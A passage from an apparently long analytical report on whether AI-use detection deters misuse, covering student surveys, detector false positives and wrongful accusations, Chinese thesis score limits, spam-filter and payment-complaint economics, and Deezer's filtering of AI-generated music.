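Both threats had large effects on the answers. Playfoot and colleagues report a partial eta squared of 0.472 for the straight-line effect of risk and 0.438 for that of punishment. This statistic runs from 0 to 1, and here it compares the average decline in willingness with how much individual students departed from that average. Researchers conventionally call anything above 0.14 large, but values tend to be high when each person answers every version of a question, because the calculation then excludes stable differences between people.

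With no risk of being caught, students' average willingness to cheat was between "slightly" and "moderately". As the risk rose, willingness fell quickly at first, then more slowly, and stopped falling once the risk reached 75%. Willingness also dropped when students imagined having to redo the assignment, and dropped further if the new mark was capped at a bare pass. Harsher penalties had no detectable further effect, except that expulsion deterred somewhat more than the capped resubmission.

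This fits Nagin's view that severity adds little once a penalty is unpleasant. It also suggests that a university could deter the most misuse by raising the perceived risk where it is very low, since students responded most sharply at the bottom of the scale. But it doesn't test Becker's claim that a small chance of a heavy penalty deters as well as a large chance of a light one. The students considered risk and punishment in separate questions, so none had to weigh a 5% chance of expulsion against a 50% chance of having to resubmit.

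The students who cared least about their degrees were the most willing to use AI, so their willingness had the most room to fall. Playfoot and colleagues measured "degree apathy" on a seven-point scale that covers, for instance, whether a student enrolled only because she did not know what else to do. Each extra point roughly doubled the odds that a student would consider using AI. The apathetic students were much more willing than the others when the risk of detection was low, but the difference shrank as the risk rose. Among the more committed students, willingness was already low at a 25% risk, and no single further increase in risk reduced it detectably.

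All of these results concern what students expect they would do. Degree apathy predicted willingness to use AI but not past use, which is a reason not to treat the two as the same. However, only about 24 students admitted past use, so the study could have missed a real link. The questions also asked about AI "help" without saying that it broke a rule. Students were told the risk of detection, which nobody tells them in real life, and those who see seven rising levels of risk in a row can easily guess that their answers are supposed to fall.

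Students who have broken rules on AI use cite workload and deadlines more often than a low risk of detection. *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (de Souza Santos, Destefanis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 software engineering students in many countries about occasions when they had used AI against course rules or expectations. Asked what had made this easier or more tempting, 78% chose heavy workload or clashing deadlines, 37% chose limited checking by teachers, 34% chose a belief that nobody would detect it, and 34% chose unclear or missing rules.

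Of these students, 45% expected to fail the course or receive a zero if the university formally identified such use, and a further 16% expected suspension or expulsion. Only 14% expected little or no consequence. So about six in ten had gone ahead even though they thought the offence carried a serious penalty, probably because many of them doubted that they would be penalised. One student said that online assessment made detection less frightening because nobody could physically catch you.

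These percentages cannot measure how well threats work, because everyone in the sample had already broken a rule or believed they had. The study's design excluded students whom the same penalties had deterred. Students also gain more from using AI when deadlines clash, as reviewers do when they are overloaded, so moving a deadline could prevent some misuse that a detector would not.

Anonymous surveys show that many students will admit to breaking a ban on AI. Delphino surveyed an online master's class in computer science at Georgia Tech and received 49 usable responses from about 120 students. About 28% admitted using AI to generate code for an assignment when the teacher did not allow it, and about half would not completely rule out doing so in future. Only one of those who had admitted it accepted Delphino's invitation to an interview. The others may have feared being identified, which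 would be some evidence that students take the threat of detection seriously even when it does not stop them.

### A programming course that records every step

Purdue University's C programming course shows how much AI use can persist when students know their work is being recorded. Students write their code on a university server, which saves a copy each time they test it. Teachers tell them this in class, and an on-screen message repeats it.

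*Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches these saved copies for signs of AI. It looks for language features that the course has not taught, assignments finished implausibly fast, and bursts of at least 30 new lines added at 15 or more lines a minute, which suggest pasting. In spring 2026, three staff members independently reviewed the students with the highest scores, then met to agree on each case. They flagged 267 (45.7%) of the 584 students who had taken the first midterm.

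The reviewers gave students the benefit of the doubt, and only four of the 150 highest scorers had too little evidence against them to pursue. The true share may therefore be higher than 45.7%, though some flagged students may have had innocent explanations that the reviewers missed. The supervised written exams provide a partial check. Flagged students averaged 61.9%, against 73.5% for the others, and students with more flagged assignments generally did worse. This could be because they had not learned to write the code themselves, or because weaker students turned to AI more often.

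Monitoring did not deter nearly half the class. It may have deterred others, but the course had no unmonitored group for comparison. Racovan and colleagues do not say whether students knew that staff would search the saved copies for AI. Average scores on the Argus scale rose from 4.2 in spring 2025 to 11.9 in spring 2026, when staff first used the scale. Better coding tools probably explain most of the rise, and any deterrent effect was too small to offset them.

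Some students tried to hide the evidence. In many cases, though Racovan and colleagues do not say how many, the Argus score was high while a student was working and fell sharply just before the deadline. The staff judged that this usually meant the student was deleting suspicious-looking code. A detector that examined only the final version would have missed some of this, and Racovan and colleagues found that intermediate copies often revealed more than the finished program. The saved history therefore makes concealment harder in a way that a classifier run on finished essays cannot.

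Copying between students, meanwhile, became rare. The course also runs MOSS, an older program that compares students' code, and in spring 2026 it found only two or three suspicious cases per assignment, far fewer than in earlier years. Fear of MOSS probably doesn't explain the drop, because the program was not new. Students may have switched to chatbots, which are quicker than asking a classmate and can write code that doesn't resemble anyone else's. Counting only MOSS matches would have shown a fall in cheating, even though staff flagged almost half the class for using AI that term.

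## Wrongful accusations and what honest writers do to avoid them

Detectors also change how honest writers behave. To guard against false accusations, some write more plainly or collect proof of their work, and a few have taken up AI tools. A university that defends its detector as a deterrent has to count these effects as drawbacks.

### Who gets flagged, and why

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) recounts that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of these essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven detectors flagged the same fifth of the TOEFL essays.

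Liang and colleagues attributed the errors to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely words. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly pick high-probability words. People with a limited English vocabulary also write predictably. When Al Ali and colleagues measured the same essays with a newer model, the averages corresponded to a perplexity of about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones.

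American eighth-graders and TOEFL candidates differ in more than their first language, so comparing their essays could not by itself show that wording caused the false flags. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, explains that Liang and colleagues tested this by asking ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays a native speaker's vocabulary. False flags fell sharply. When they simplified the American essays, false flags rose. An honest student could therefore have lowered her risk of being accused by having a chatbot revise her vocabulary.

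Newer detectors do better. Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme, a commercial classifier, on the same essays. It wrongly flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%), compared with 48% for the best detector in 2023, and none of the American essays. With so few essays, the true rate for TOEFL essays could be from about 15% to 33%, and other products may do better or worse. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so something else must explain the remaining gap between the two groups.

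The bias also depends on the language. In Czech, Plagramme flagged 2% of learners' essays and 1% of native pupils' essays, a difference that chance could easily produce. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that learners of Czech, which has complicated word endings, make many grammatical errors. Errors make text less predictable to a language model, which offsets the effect of a small vocabulary.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared manuscripts by non-native academics with professionally edited versions of the same manuscripts, rather than comparing different groups of people. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates of 13 freely available detectors ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that did the editing. The study shows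 that style affects scores, but it does not measure bias because it had no native writers for comparison.

A detector can avoid wrongly accusing honest writers by flagging very little. Binoculars, the detector with the 0.0% rate, caught only 21.6% of fully AI-written reviews in the harder part of Saha and colleagues' test.

Autistic people often report false accusations, and some suspect that their formal or repetitive style is the cause. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The gap remained when the researchers cut every post to 300 words (1.7% against 1.2%). The difference is at most one extra flag for every 200 posts. OpenAI built the detector in 2019 to recognise a model that is now obsolete,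 so the result is a reason to test current products but doesn't show how often they flag autistic students' work.

A classifier without this bias could still lead to more accusations against non-native writers, because some of them rely on AI to correct their English. The best classifiers will flag some of these corrections, even where the rules allow them.

### What an accusation costs

An accusation can harm a student even if the university later drops it. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes a nursing student at Australian Catholic University who waited six months to be cleared. In the meantime her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she was not offered a graduate position. A paramedic student handed over dozens of pages of evidence after a detector attributed 84% of his essay to AI. Staff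 asked some students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended.

According to internal documents, the university had nearly 6,000 misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation, but would not say how many students it had wrongly accused. It may have dismissed some cases only because the evidence was weak, so this share is not an estimate of how many accused students were innocent. The university also said it immediately dismissed any case based on the detector alone, but emails and documents obtained by ABC News indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. The university abandoned the detector in March 2025.

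Human review before a penalty would not have spared these students, because the investigation itself harmed them. A university that counts only wrongful findings of guilt will therefore underestimate p0 in the basic calculation.

The best-documented court case concerns Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York. His history professor gave an essay zero after Turnitin's detector scored it as 100% AI-generated, and the university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both classified it as human-written. His parents hired a lawyer when they learned that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*.

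In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge, Marber (2026), annulled the finding and ordered the university to expunge it from Newby's record. The professor had emailed Newby that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and had encouraged him to contest the accusation. Marber held that this email undermined the case against Newby. She also found that the university had ignored the other detectors' results, denied him an adviser and let the same official decide both the case and the appeal. CBS News reported that the court had found Newby did not use AI, but Marber made no such finding. She also did not hold that Turnitin is unreliable, so a university with a fairer procedure might have won with the same score.

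Surveys give some figures on accusations, but none isolates false flags by software. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI. Twice as many Black teenagers reported this as white and Latino teenagers. Some of the accusations may have come from a teacher's suspicion rather than software, and some may have been true. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a survey in which 22 of 771 students said a university had investigated them. The investigations covered misconduct in general, not just AI use, and some of the 22 may have been guilty.

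### Score limits for Chinese theses

Many Chinese universities set a maximum AI-detection score for dissertations. In 2024, at least 15 announced that they would check the AI share of dissertations, with limits ranging from under 20% to 40%, according to Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site. Yicai's *Universities’ AI Detection Thresholds Draw Student Complaints Over False Positives*, based on interviews with dozens of students graduating in 2026, reports limits of 20% to 40% for undergraduates and often stricter ones for postgraduates. Students' degrees can be at stake because China's law on degrees allows universities to withhold or revoke a degree for ghostwriting. 王 (2026) notes in an education journal article, *AIGC检测介入学位论文AI代写的技术审视与法理反思*, that universities generally treat AI ghostwriting as misconduct and use outside companies' scores as their main benchmark.

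The consequences of a high AI-detection score vary by university. *畢業論文AI偵測超標會擋答辯* (林, 2026) compares three. The finance school at Jimei University requires a score below 30% before the thesis defence and again before it files the final version. At Zhejiang University of Science and Technology, a student who scores 40% or more cannot defend the thesis until a revised version passes or an appeal succeeds. Shandong University of Finance and Economics tells students with the same score to revise but does not require a second test.

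One student at the Zhejiang university said that he had written his thesis himself and that it scored 60%. He spent several days changing the wording, after which it scored under 10%. If he was telling the truth, those days of editing improved nothing but the score. The same edits would presumably have lowered the score of a thesis written by a chatbot. Honest and dishonest students alike can get under a published limit by spending time on rewriting, so the limit does little to widen the gap between p1 and p0 on which deterrence depends.

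第一财经日报's *困在AI率里的毕业生* (2026), from Yicai's Chinese edition, reports that one student paid 780 yuan (roughly $110) for help lowering an AI-detection score. Another stayed up late cutting hers from 70% to about 20% so that she could defend her thesis. Chinese students had described similar efforts a year earlier. According to Asia News Network's *Artificial intelligence usage on student theses debated in Chinese universities*, some were replacing sound sentences with clumsy ones and others were using AI tools to bring their scores down.

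Lost or delayed degrees are harder to document than lost time. Scroll.in reported in 2025 that failing the checks could lead to delayed graduation or expulsion. But an official at the Zhejiang university told a newspaper in June 2026 that no student there had graduated late because of the AI check. Students can also face consequences after they graduate. 钛媒体's *这届毕业生，卡在 AI 率里*, an October 2026 feature, describes a woman whose university called her back a year after she had graduated because a spot check had scored her thesis at 47%. A staff member warned her that this might affect the degree she already held.

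Critics of the limits often point out that detectors have attributed more than 80% of passages from classic authors such as Zhu Ziqing and Lu Xun to AI, an example given in *As Chinese universities use AI detectors to screen theses* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because famous texts appear many times in the training data of language models, which can therefore predict them unusually well. The same is not true of a new thesis. The four scholars Xinhua interviewed made the better objection that a percentage cannot show whether a student polished her sentences or had a chatbot write the argument, and they agreed that it should not decide a case.

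### Writing for the detector

Outside China, most evidence of defensive writing is anecdotal. A British history and film student told a focus group that she had stopped using semicolons because she feared a detector would take them for AI. Dickinson's *AI enforcement apparatus exists to punish the anxious middle* draws on three such groups and a survey of over a thousand students, but gives no figure for how many change their style. On Techdirt, a parent describes a school detector that rated a child's essay as 18% AI-written until the child replaced "devoid" with "without".

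Students also run their own work through detectors. *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (Moorhouse and Jia, 2026) describes online sellers who offer reports from the same software that universities use, for a few dollars each. Students buy a report, edit the essay and sometimes repeat the process until the score looks safe. Some deliberately add grammatical mistakes. Several buyers complained that the software had stored their drafts and then matched the final essay to them as plagiarism. Moorhouse and Jia, who teach English in Hong Kong, believe the practice is becoming common but acknowledge that they do not know how large the market is. Their observations also cover students who used AI and want to hide it.

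Other students keep a document's version history, or use software that records keystrokes, to show that a text grew sentence by sentence. This evidence is more useful than a low detector score, and NeurIPS accepted version histories from some of the authors it suspected. But a keystroke record doesn't show who composed the words, since anyone can type out a chatbot's answer by hand. Recording keystrokes also requires honest writers to submit to surveillance before anyone has accused them.

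A few students have responded by using AI more. Techdirt quotes Dadland Maye, who teaches writing at the City University of New York, on a student who first used AI tools after hearing that dashes trigger detectors. She wanted to see whether her own writing would be flagged. Another student subscribed to several AI services to learn how to protect herself after a different teacher falsely accused her. Techdirt concludes that detectors push honest students towards AI, but a few cases from one teacher cannot show whether detectors cause more AI use than they prevent.

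These habits make flag counts even harder to interpret. If honest students learn which phrases to avoid, a detector will wrongly flag fewer of them, and the count will fall even if misuse stays the same.

### Why universities have switched detectors off

Several American universities disabled Turnitin's AI detector soon after its launch in 2023. Vanderbilt did so that August, after estimating that a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about 750 wrongly flagged papers a year. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes similar positions from other universities' pages. Yale's teaching centre does not endorse detection software, Cornell advises that such software is unlikely to provide a workable solution, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison decided not to offer a detector.

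When Washington State cancelled its contract in 2026, Davis named six other research universities that had banned the detector in misconduct cases, including Berkeley, Michigan State and the University of Washington. He objected to the false positives, the distress to students, and the fact that only instructors could see the score, which kept students from raising a problem beforehand. The Chinese system's solution to that last problem also lets everyone edit until they pass. According to the WSU Faculty Senate, some faculty members wanted to know how the university had measured the distress and complained that the cancellation came mid-semester. The memo does not discuss whether the detector had deterred anyone.

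Other institutions have kept detectors but limited how much weight a score carries as evidence. For *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, Mashabane (2026) contacted nine South African universities. Some had stopped using their detectors, one had never had a detector, and many stressed that a score is not conclusive evidence of misconduct.

Some universities left Turnitin for reasons other than false accusations. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (2026) reports a dispute about data, in which Turnitin denies the accusation. Arcadia University, in Pennsylvania, let its contract for the AI detector lapse over similar terms. Capilano University, in Canada, gave budget, privacy and fairness among its reasons in *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026). Counting the universities that dropped Turnitin therefore overstates how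 many judged its detector too inaccurate.

Detectors are still widely used. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers said they used detectors regularly. Undark (2025) reported that more than 16,000 institutions license Turnitin's software, although many may use it only to check for plagiarism.

### Honest students and unchecked cheating

The strongest argument for keeping detectors is that honest students also suffer when nobody catches those who cheat. The student who avoids semicolons told Dickinson's focus group that she had earned marks in the 60s without AI, while someone who used it had got 75. Another participant described a hard-working international student who avoided AI, got disappointing grades and then started using it because he felt forced to. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a survey in which the share of British undergraduates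 who put AI text directly into their assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. If a university drops its detector without replacing it, a few students will avoid a false accusation, but many more may have to compete with classmates who use chatbots.

The best detectors also make far fewer mistakes than those of 2023. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 human texts in Desai and colleagues' test. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, a teacher checked 278 student responses written before ChatGPT and found no false flags. Do, who runs an education technology company and criticizes detectors, mentions a study that found none among 160 student assignments. The last two samples are so small that they could have missed a true false-positive rate of 1%. Still, a university that uses a detector this accurate only as a reason to talk to the student is in a much better position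 than one that fails students based on a 2023 detector's score.

The teacher's check also offers weak evidence of deterrence. Pangram flagged 42% of the 50 responses sampled from autumn 2025 as AI or mixed, but only 6% of the 50 from the following spring. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The students may have used AI less or hidden it better, or the two classes may have differed.

### Whom the threat frightens

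Dickinson argues that detection mainly punishes an "anxious middle" of students who are tempted to use AI, do it clumsily and feel guilty. He says determined cheats have little to fear because they know how to avoid being flagged. One student on a health course said the thought of being thrown off it had probably put her off using AI. Dickinson treats such dread as a harm, but it also seems to have deterred her.

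His evidence comes mostly from students who were willing to talk about it, and he concedes that determined cheats were unlikely to confess. He also says that students who avoid AI on principle don't worry about detection, but soon afterwards he quotes one who worries about her own punctuation, so the groups are probably less distinct than he suggests.

The survey by Playfoot and colleagues provides some evidence to the contrary, since a higher stated risk most deterred those keenest to use AI. Outside a survey, however, a student who has tested a humaniser against the university's detector can be fairly confident of escaping detection, while an honest student cannot know which of her sentences might look artificial. This uncertainty makes honest students anxious but prevents no misuse, since they had not planned to cheat.

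Detection very likely frightens many cautious people who were never going to misuse AI, while the most skilful cheats have reason to ignore it. Researchers don't yet know whether, on average, it frightens cautious students more than those determined to cheat. Finding out would require asking the same students, anonymously, how likely they thought they were to be flagged, whether they had misused AI, and what they had changed in their writing to avoid suspicion.

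## Spam and AI music: removing the payoff without catching the sender

Mail providers and music services mostly use detectors to filter content, whereas universities use them to accuse people. Filtering is a form of situational prevention and can work without penalizing anyone, but its effectiveness depends heavily on the sender's costs.

### What a filter does to a spammer's profit

Suppose a spammer sends N messages at a cost of k each. A share d gets past the filters, a share c of those leads to a sale, and each sale earns the spammer m. Then

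profit = N × (d × c × m − k)

If 20% of spam messages get through, one delivered message in 2.5 million produces a sale, and each sale earns $50, then 100 million messages bring in $400 on average. A better filter that halves the share getting through would reduce that income to $200.

A spammer who pays 10 cents per million messages sees his profit fall from $390 to $190, but he can recover nearly all of the loss by doubling his volume to 200 million messages, for a profit of $380. A spammer who pays $3 per million goes from a profit of $100 to a loss of $100, and would lose more by sending more. The better filter therefore stops spammers who pay between $2 and $4 per million, and gives those with the lowest costs a reason to send more.

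### A campaign measured from the inside

These figures resemble those of a real campaign. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control. The operator sent instructions to the computers through relays. The researchers ran eight relays of their own and changed the links in the outgoing e-mails to point to a harmless copy of the online pharmacy the spam advertised. The copy showed an error message at checkout, and the researchers counted everyone who got that far as a buyer.

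Over 26 days, the relays passed on instructions to send 347.6 million pharmacy e-mails. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them (23.8%), and the links drew 10,522 visits. The visitors made 28 attempted purchases totaling $2,731.88, or one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million e-mails.

At the going rate of about $80 per million messages, sending the e-mails would have cost more than $25,000. A spammer typically kept about half of the sale price, so the rate would have had to be 20 times lower for a spammer who hired a sender to break even. Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues suspect that the botnet's owners ran the campaign themselves, in which case their main cost was the wages of two or three good programmers. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the botnet, from which they extrapolated total sales of roughly $3.5 million a year. They acknowledge that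 this estimate, based on 28 sales, could easily be far off.

Some filters already blocked almost all spam. Of the messages sent to the researchers' test accounts, about 7 in 100,000 reached a Gmail inbox, 2 in 100,000 reached a Yahoo inbox and none reached a Hotmail inbox. But those three providers hosted only about a sixth of the addresses that Storm targeted, and many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective protection, so the spammers still had plenty of other recipients.

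Filtering did change how spammers worked. Kanich and colleagues explain that blacklists of known senders pushed spammers towards botnets, whose machines had no record of sending spam, and that filters based on wording led them to vary each message slightly. Filters also led them to send more. By 2008 the worldwide total was an estimated 120 billion messages a day.

### The McColo shutdown

In November 2008, two internet providers cut off the web host McColo after seeing evidence of what its customers were doing. McColo housed the control servers of several large botnets. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) attributed more than 75% of the world's spam to them. The hijacked computers in these botnets kept running but stopped receiving instructions.

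Spam fell at once, and Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of spam sources, recorded a drop of about 60% in attempted deliveries. Other reported drops ranged from 5% to 90%. The low figures probably came from mail systems that counted only the messages a blocklist had let through, and so had never counted most of the botnets' messages. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) reports that Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge studied one British internet provider and found that the fall differed between recipients. Some anti-spam methods also worked less well afterwards.

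Spam volumes began to rise again within two weeks and, by Google's count, had returned to their old level by the second half of March 2009. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009), which used a security company's data, also found a full recovery.

The shutdown looks like incapacitation rather than deterrence. When McColo got back online for a few hours through another provider, Spamhaus saw its botnets sending spam again, so their owners had evidently not been frightened off. Spam was also no less profitable for anyone who could find another host, so there was no reason for the drop in spam to last.

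### Cutting off the payments

A spammer who sells goods also needs a way to take money. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, bought pills, fake watches and pirated software from the sites, and traced where the money went. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised them.

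Other parts of the business were cheap to replace. A new web address cost less than a dollar in bulk, and hosting was available for $30 a month. A new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took days or weeks to arrange. Few banks would knowingly accept such customers, and only Visa and Mastercard reached most Western buyers. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers.

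Brand owners soon tried something similar. A company would buy a counterfeit of its own product, use the card record to identify the seller's bank, and complain to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales networks for two years and learned which of their merchant accounts had drawn complaints. Those accounts usually disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened after an account went out of use.

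| What the seller did next | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Moved to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Completed no further test purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers from bank to bank, but sellers were hardly more likely to stop trading after a complaint than after an account closed for other reasons. The results differed by trade. Among pharmacies, purchases stopped after 4 of 32 account closures with complaints, a lower rate than without complaints. Among sellers of pirated software, purchases stopped after 6 of 16 closures with complaints, compared with 8 of 44 without.

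The software numbers are small enough that chance could explain the gap, but messages from the sellers' side suggest the effect was real. One network told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and asked them to stop sending customers. A little later, a forum member wrote that all such networks had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute the effect to persistent complaints. One large software company had complained about every network and then about each new account, so a bank that took on a software seller could expect trouble almost immediately. Complaints against the pharmacies were less consistent, and the pharmacies were richer and more sophisticated.

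Sellers who survived still lost money. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who had to leave could forfeit that money, which in many cases exceeded $1 million. Defending against undercover buyers was also expensive. Two networks began asking customers for identity documents, and a spammer working for one of them complained that only about 10% of his orders were now going through.

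Other sellers found cheaper ways around the complaints. Two software networks removed the complaining company's products but kept selling pirated copies of other companies' software, which left that company without grounds to complain. Some pharmacies replaced brand names with generic ones. Pharmacies also disguised their payments as purchases of groceries or cosmetics. The share of their transactions with a false category rose from about a tenth in 2010 to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study. Attempts to switch to PayPal or Bitcoin apparently failed because customers wanted to use their cards.

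McCoy and colleagues tracked accounts and purchases, not the volume of spam, so it is unclear how many e-mails the complaints prevented. The approach also doesn't work against spam that sells nothing. Another Storm campaign, which involved no bank, used a fake electronic postcard to trick people into installing the botnet's software, and succeeded about once in every 265,000 e-mails.

### What AI could change for spammers

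The Storm and payment studies predate chatbots by more than a decade, so they cannot show how well today's filters catch AI-written spam. They do suggest that AI would save spammers little money on writing, since Storm's software already assembled a different message for each recipient from templates. A blacklist of sending machines works the same way whoever wrote the message. AI should help spammers more against filters based on wording, and perhaps most by persuading a larger share of readers.

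That last change could bring in new senders. At $80 per million messages, a spammer who hired someone to send them would have needed 20 times as many buyers to break even. Tailoring messages to each reader might attract that many, but the Storm data doesn't show that it would. Payment complaints would still work, because a bank can close a seller's account without anyone knowing whether a person or a machine wrote the advertisement.

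### AI music on Deezer

Music streaming offers the clearest recent test of filtering AI content. In January 2025, the French service Deezer launched a detector for fully AI-generated tracks. It excludes detected tracks from its automatic recommendations and editors' playlists, and since June 2025 it has labelled the albums that contain them. Listeners would struggle to identify these tracks themselves. In a survey Deezer commissioned, 97% of people failed to tell two AI songs from a human one.

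The detector searches for faint traces that music generators leave in the sound. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that it misses about two in every thousand AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. If about 90,000 human-made tracks arrive each day, that is up to nine false flags a day, or some 3,000 a year. The musicians affected would lose recommendations without being accused of anything. The detector does less well on unfamiliar generators. According to Michigan Public (2025), Deezer's researchers acknowledged that it recognises only certain tools and that people can get around it.

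Daily uploads of AI music grew ninefold in the first year and a half of filtering.

| Date | AI tracks per day | Share of all uploads | Other tracks per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | over 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | over 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
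| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| July 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | |

All the upload figures come from Deezer. The 2025 figures are from Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer, platform reveals* and *AI music invasion doubles on Deezer*, and from Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) and its November 2025 release. The January 2026 figure is from Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily*. The last two are from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) and a company press release, Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

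The last column, which counts apparently human tracks, gives a rough check on whether uploaders concealed their AI music. If large numbers of them had switched to generators that the detector misses, they would have added many tracks to that count, but it stayed between about 77,000 and 97,000 a day. Human uploads could have fallen while hidden AI uploads rose, but the simpler explanation is that most people uploading AI music did not try to evade the detector.

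Growth seems to have paused between July and October 2026. Some uploaders may have begun to give up, or Deezer may just have repeated a rounded figure. Deezer's numbers are also not entirely consistent. It detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and, according to Wendel, more than 42 million by August 2026. The difference is nearly 120,000 a day, well above the company's daily figures, perhaps because Deezer also scanned music already in its catalogue.

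### Who loses the payoff

AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer, and most uploaded AI tracks are never played. Deezer credits its own measures for this, but it has published no figure for the share of plays before filtering began. The gap between AI's share of uploads and its share of plays also overstates the effect of these measures, because plays include decades of older music and new tracks by unknown artists rarely find an audience.

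Deezer found that up to 85% of the plays AI tracks got in 2025 were fraudulent. Streaming services typically divide a pot of money according to plays, so a fraudster can upload tracks, have software play them repeatedly, and collect a share that would otherwise go to other musicians. AI makes it cheap to produce thousands of tracks, and fake plays spread thinly across them are harder to notice than a million plays of one track.

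Keeping AI-generated tracks out of recommendations hardly affects fraudsters, because their software plays the tracks directly. They lose the payoff when Deezer detects fake plays and refuses to pay for them, which it does for both human and AI music. Detecting AI music helps mainly by showing Deezer where to look for fake plays.

The filter affects people who want real listeners more than those who fake plays. If 85% of plays of AI tracks are fraudulent, genuine plays of them make up only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays on Deezer. Those genuine plays still earn royalties, though the company says it may later remove AI tracks or stop paying for them. A setting due before the end of 2026 would let subscribers exclude AI music from their searches, shrinking the audience further.

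Deezer does not ban AI music, so a rise in uploads does not necessarily mean a rise in misuse. Some of the 90,000 daily tracks must come from hobbyists who expect no money, although Deezer's head of research told Michigan Public that much of the AI music was essentially spam. The number of fraudulent plays over time would be a better measure of misuse, but Deezer has published only shares. Its April 2026 release gives 85% for 2025 and, further down, up to 70% for "today". The lower figure could reflect an improvement or be out of date.

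### Would uploads have grown faster without the filter?

AI uploads kept growing despite filtering, though filtering may have slowed their growth. Music generators improved and spread over the same period, and without Deezer's measures uploads might have reached 90,000 a day sooner or gone well beyond that. There is no comparison group to test this.

Comparing Deezer with another streaming service would be a poor test of whether its filter deters AI uploads. Musicians usually release their work through a distributor, which sends the same track to many services at once. Someone who earns nothing on Deezer has little reason to leave it out. Deezer could therefore receive just as many AI tracks as a service that pays for all of them, even if its filter removed all their earnings on Deezer.

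Deezer could learn more by randomly splitting uploaders into two groups. It could exclude one group's AI tracks from recommendations immediately and the other's after six months, then compare how many new tracks each group uploaded. Fraudsters should react little to this, for the reason given above, so the company would need to count their tracks separately. A trial on payments would reveal more about fraud but be harder to defend, since the company would have to keep paying for plays it knew to be fake.

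### Earnings on other services

Uploaders' earnings on other platforms probably matter more than anything Deezer does. Suppose a set of AI tracks earns $100 a month, including $5 from Deezer, and costs $10 to produce and distribute. Even a perfect filter on Deezer would lower the monthly profit only from $90 to $85.

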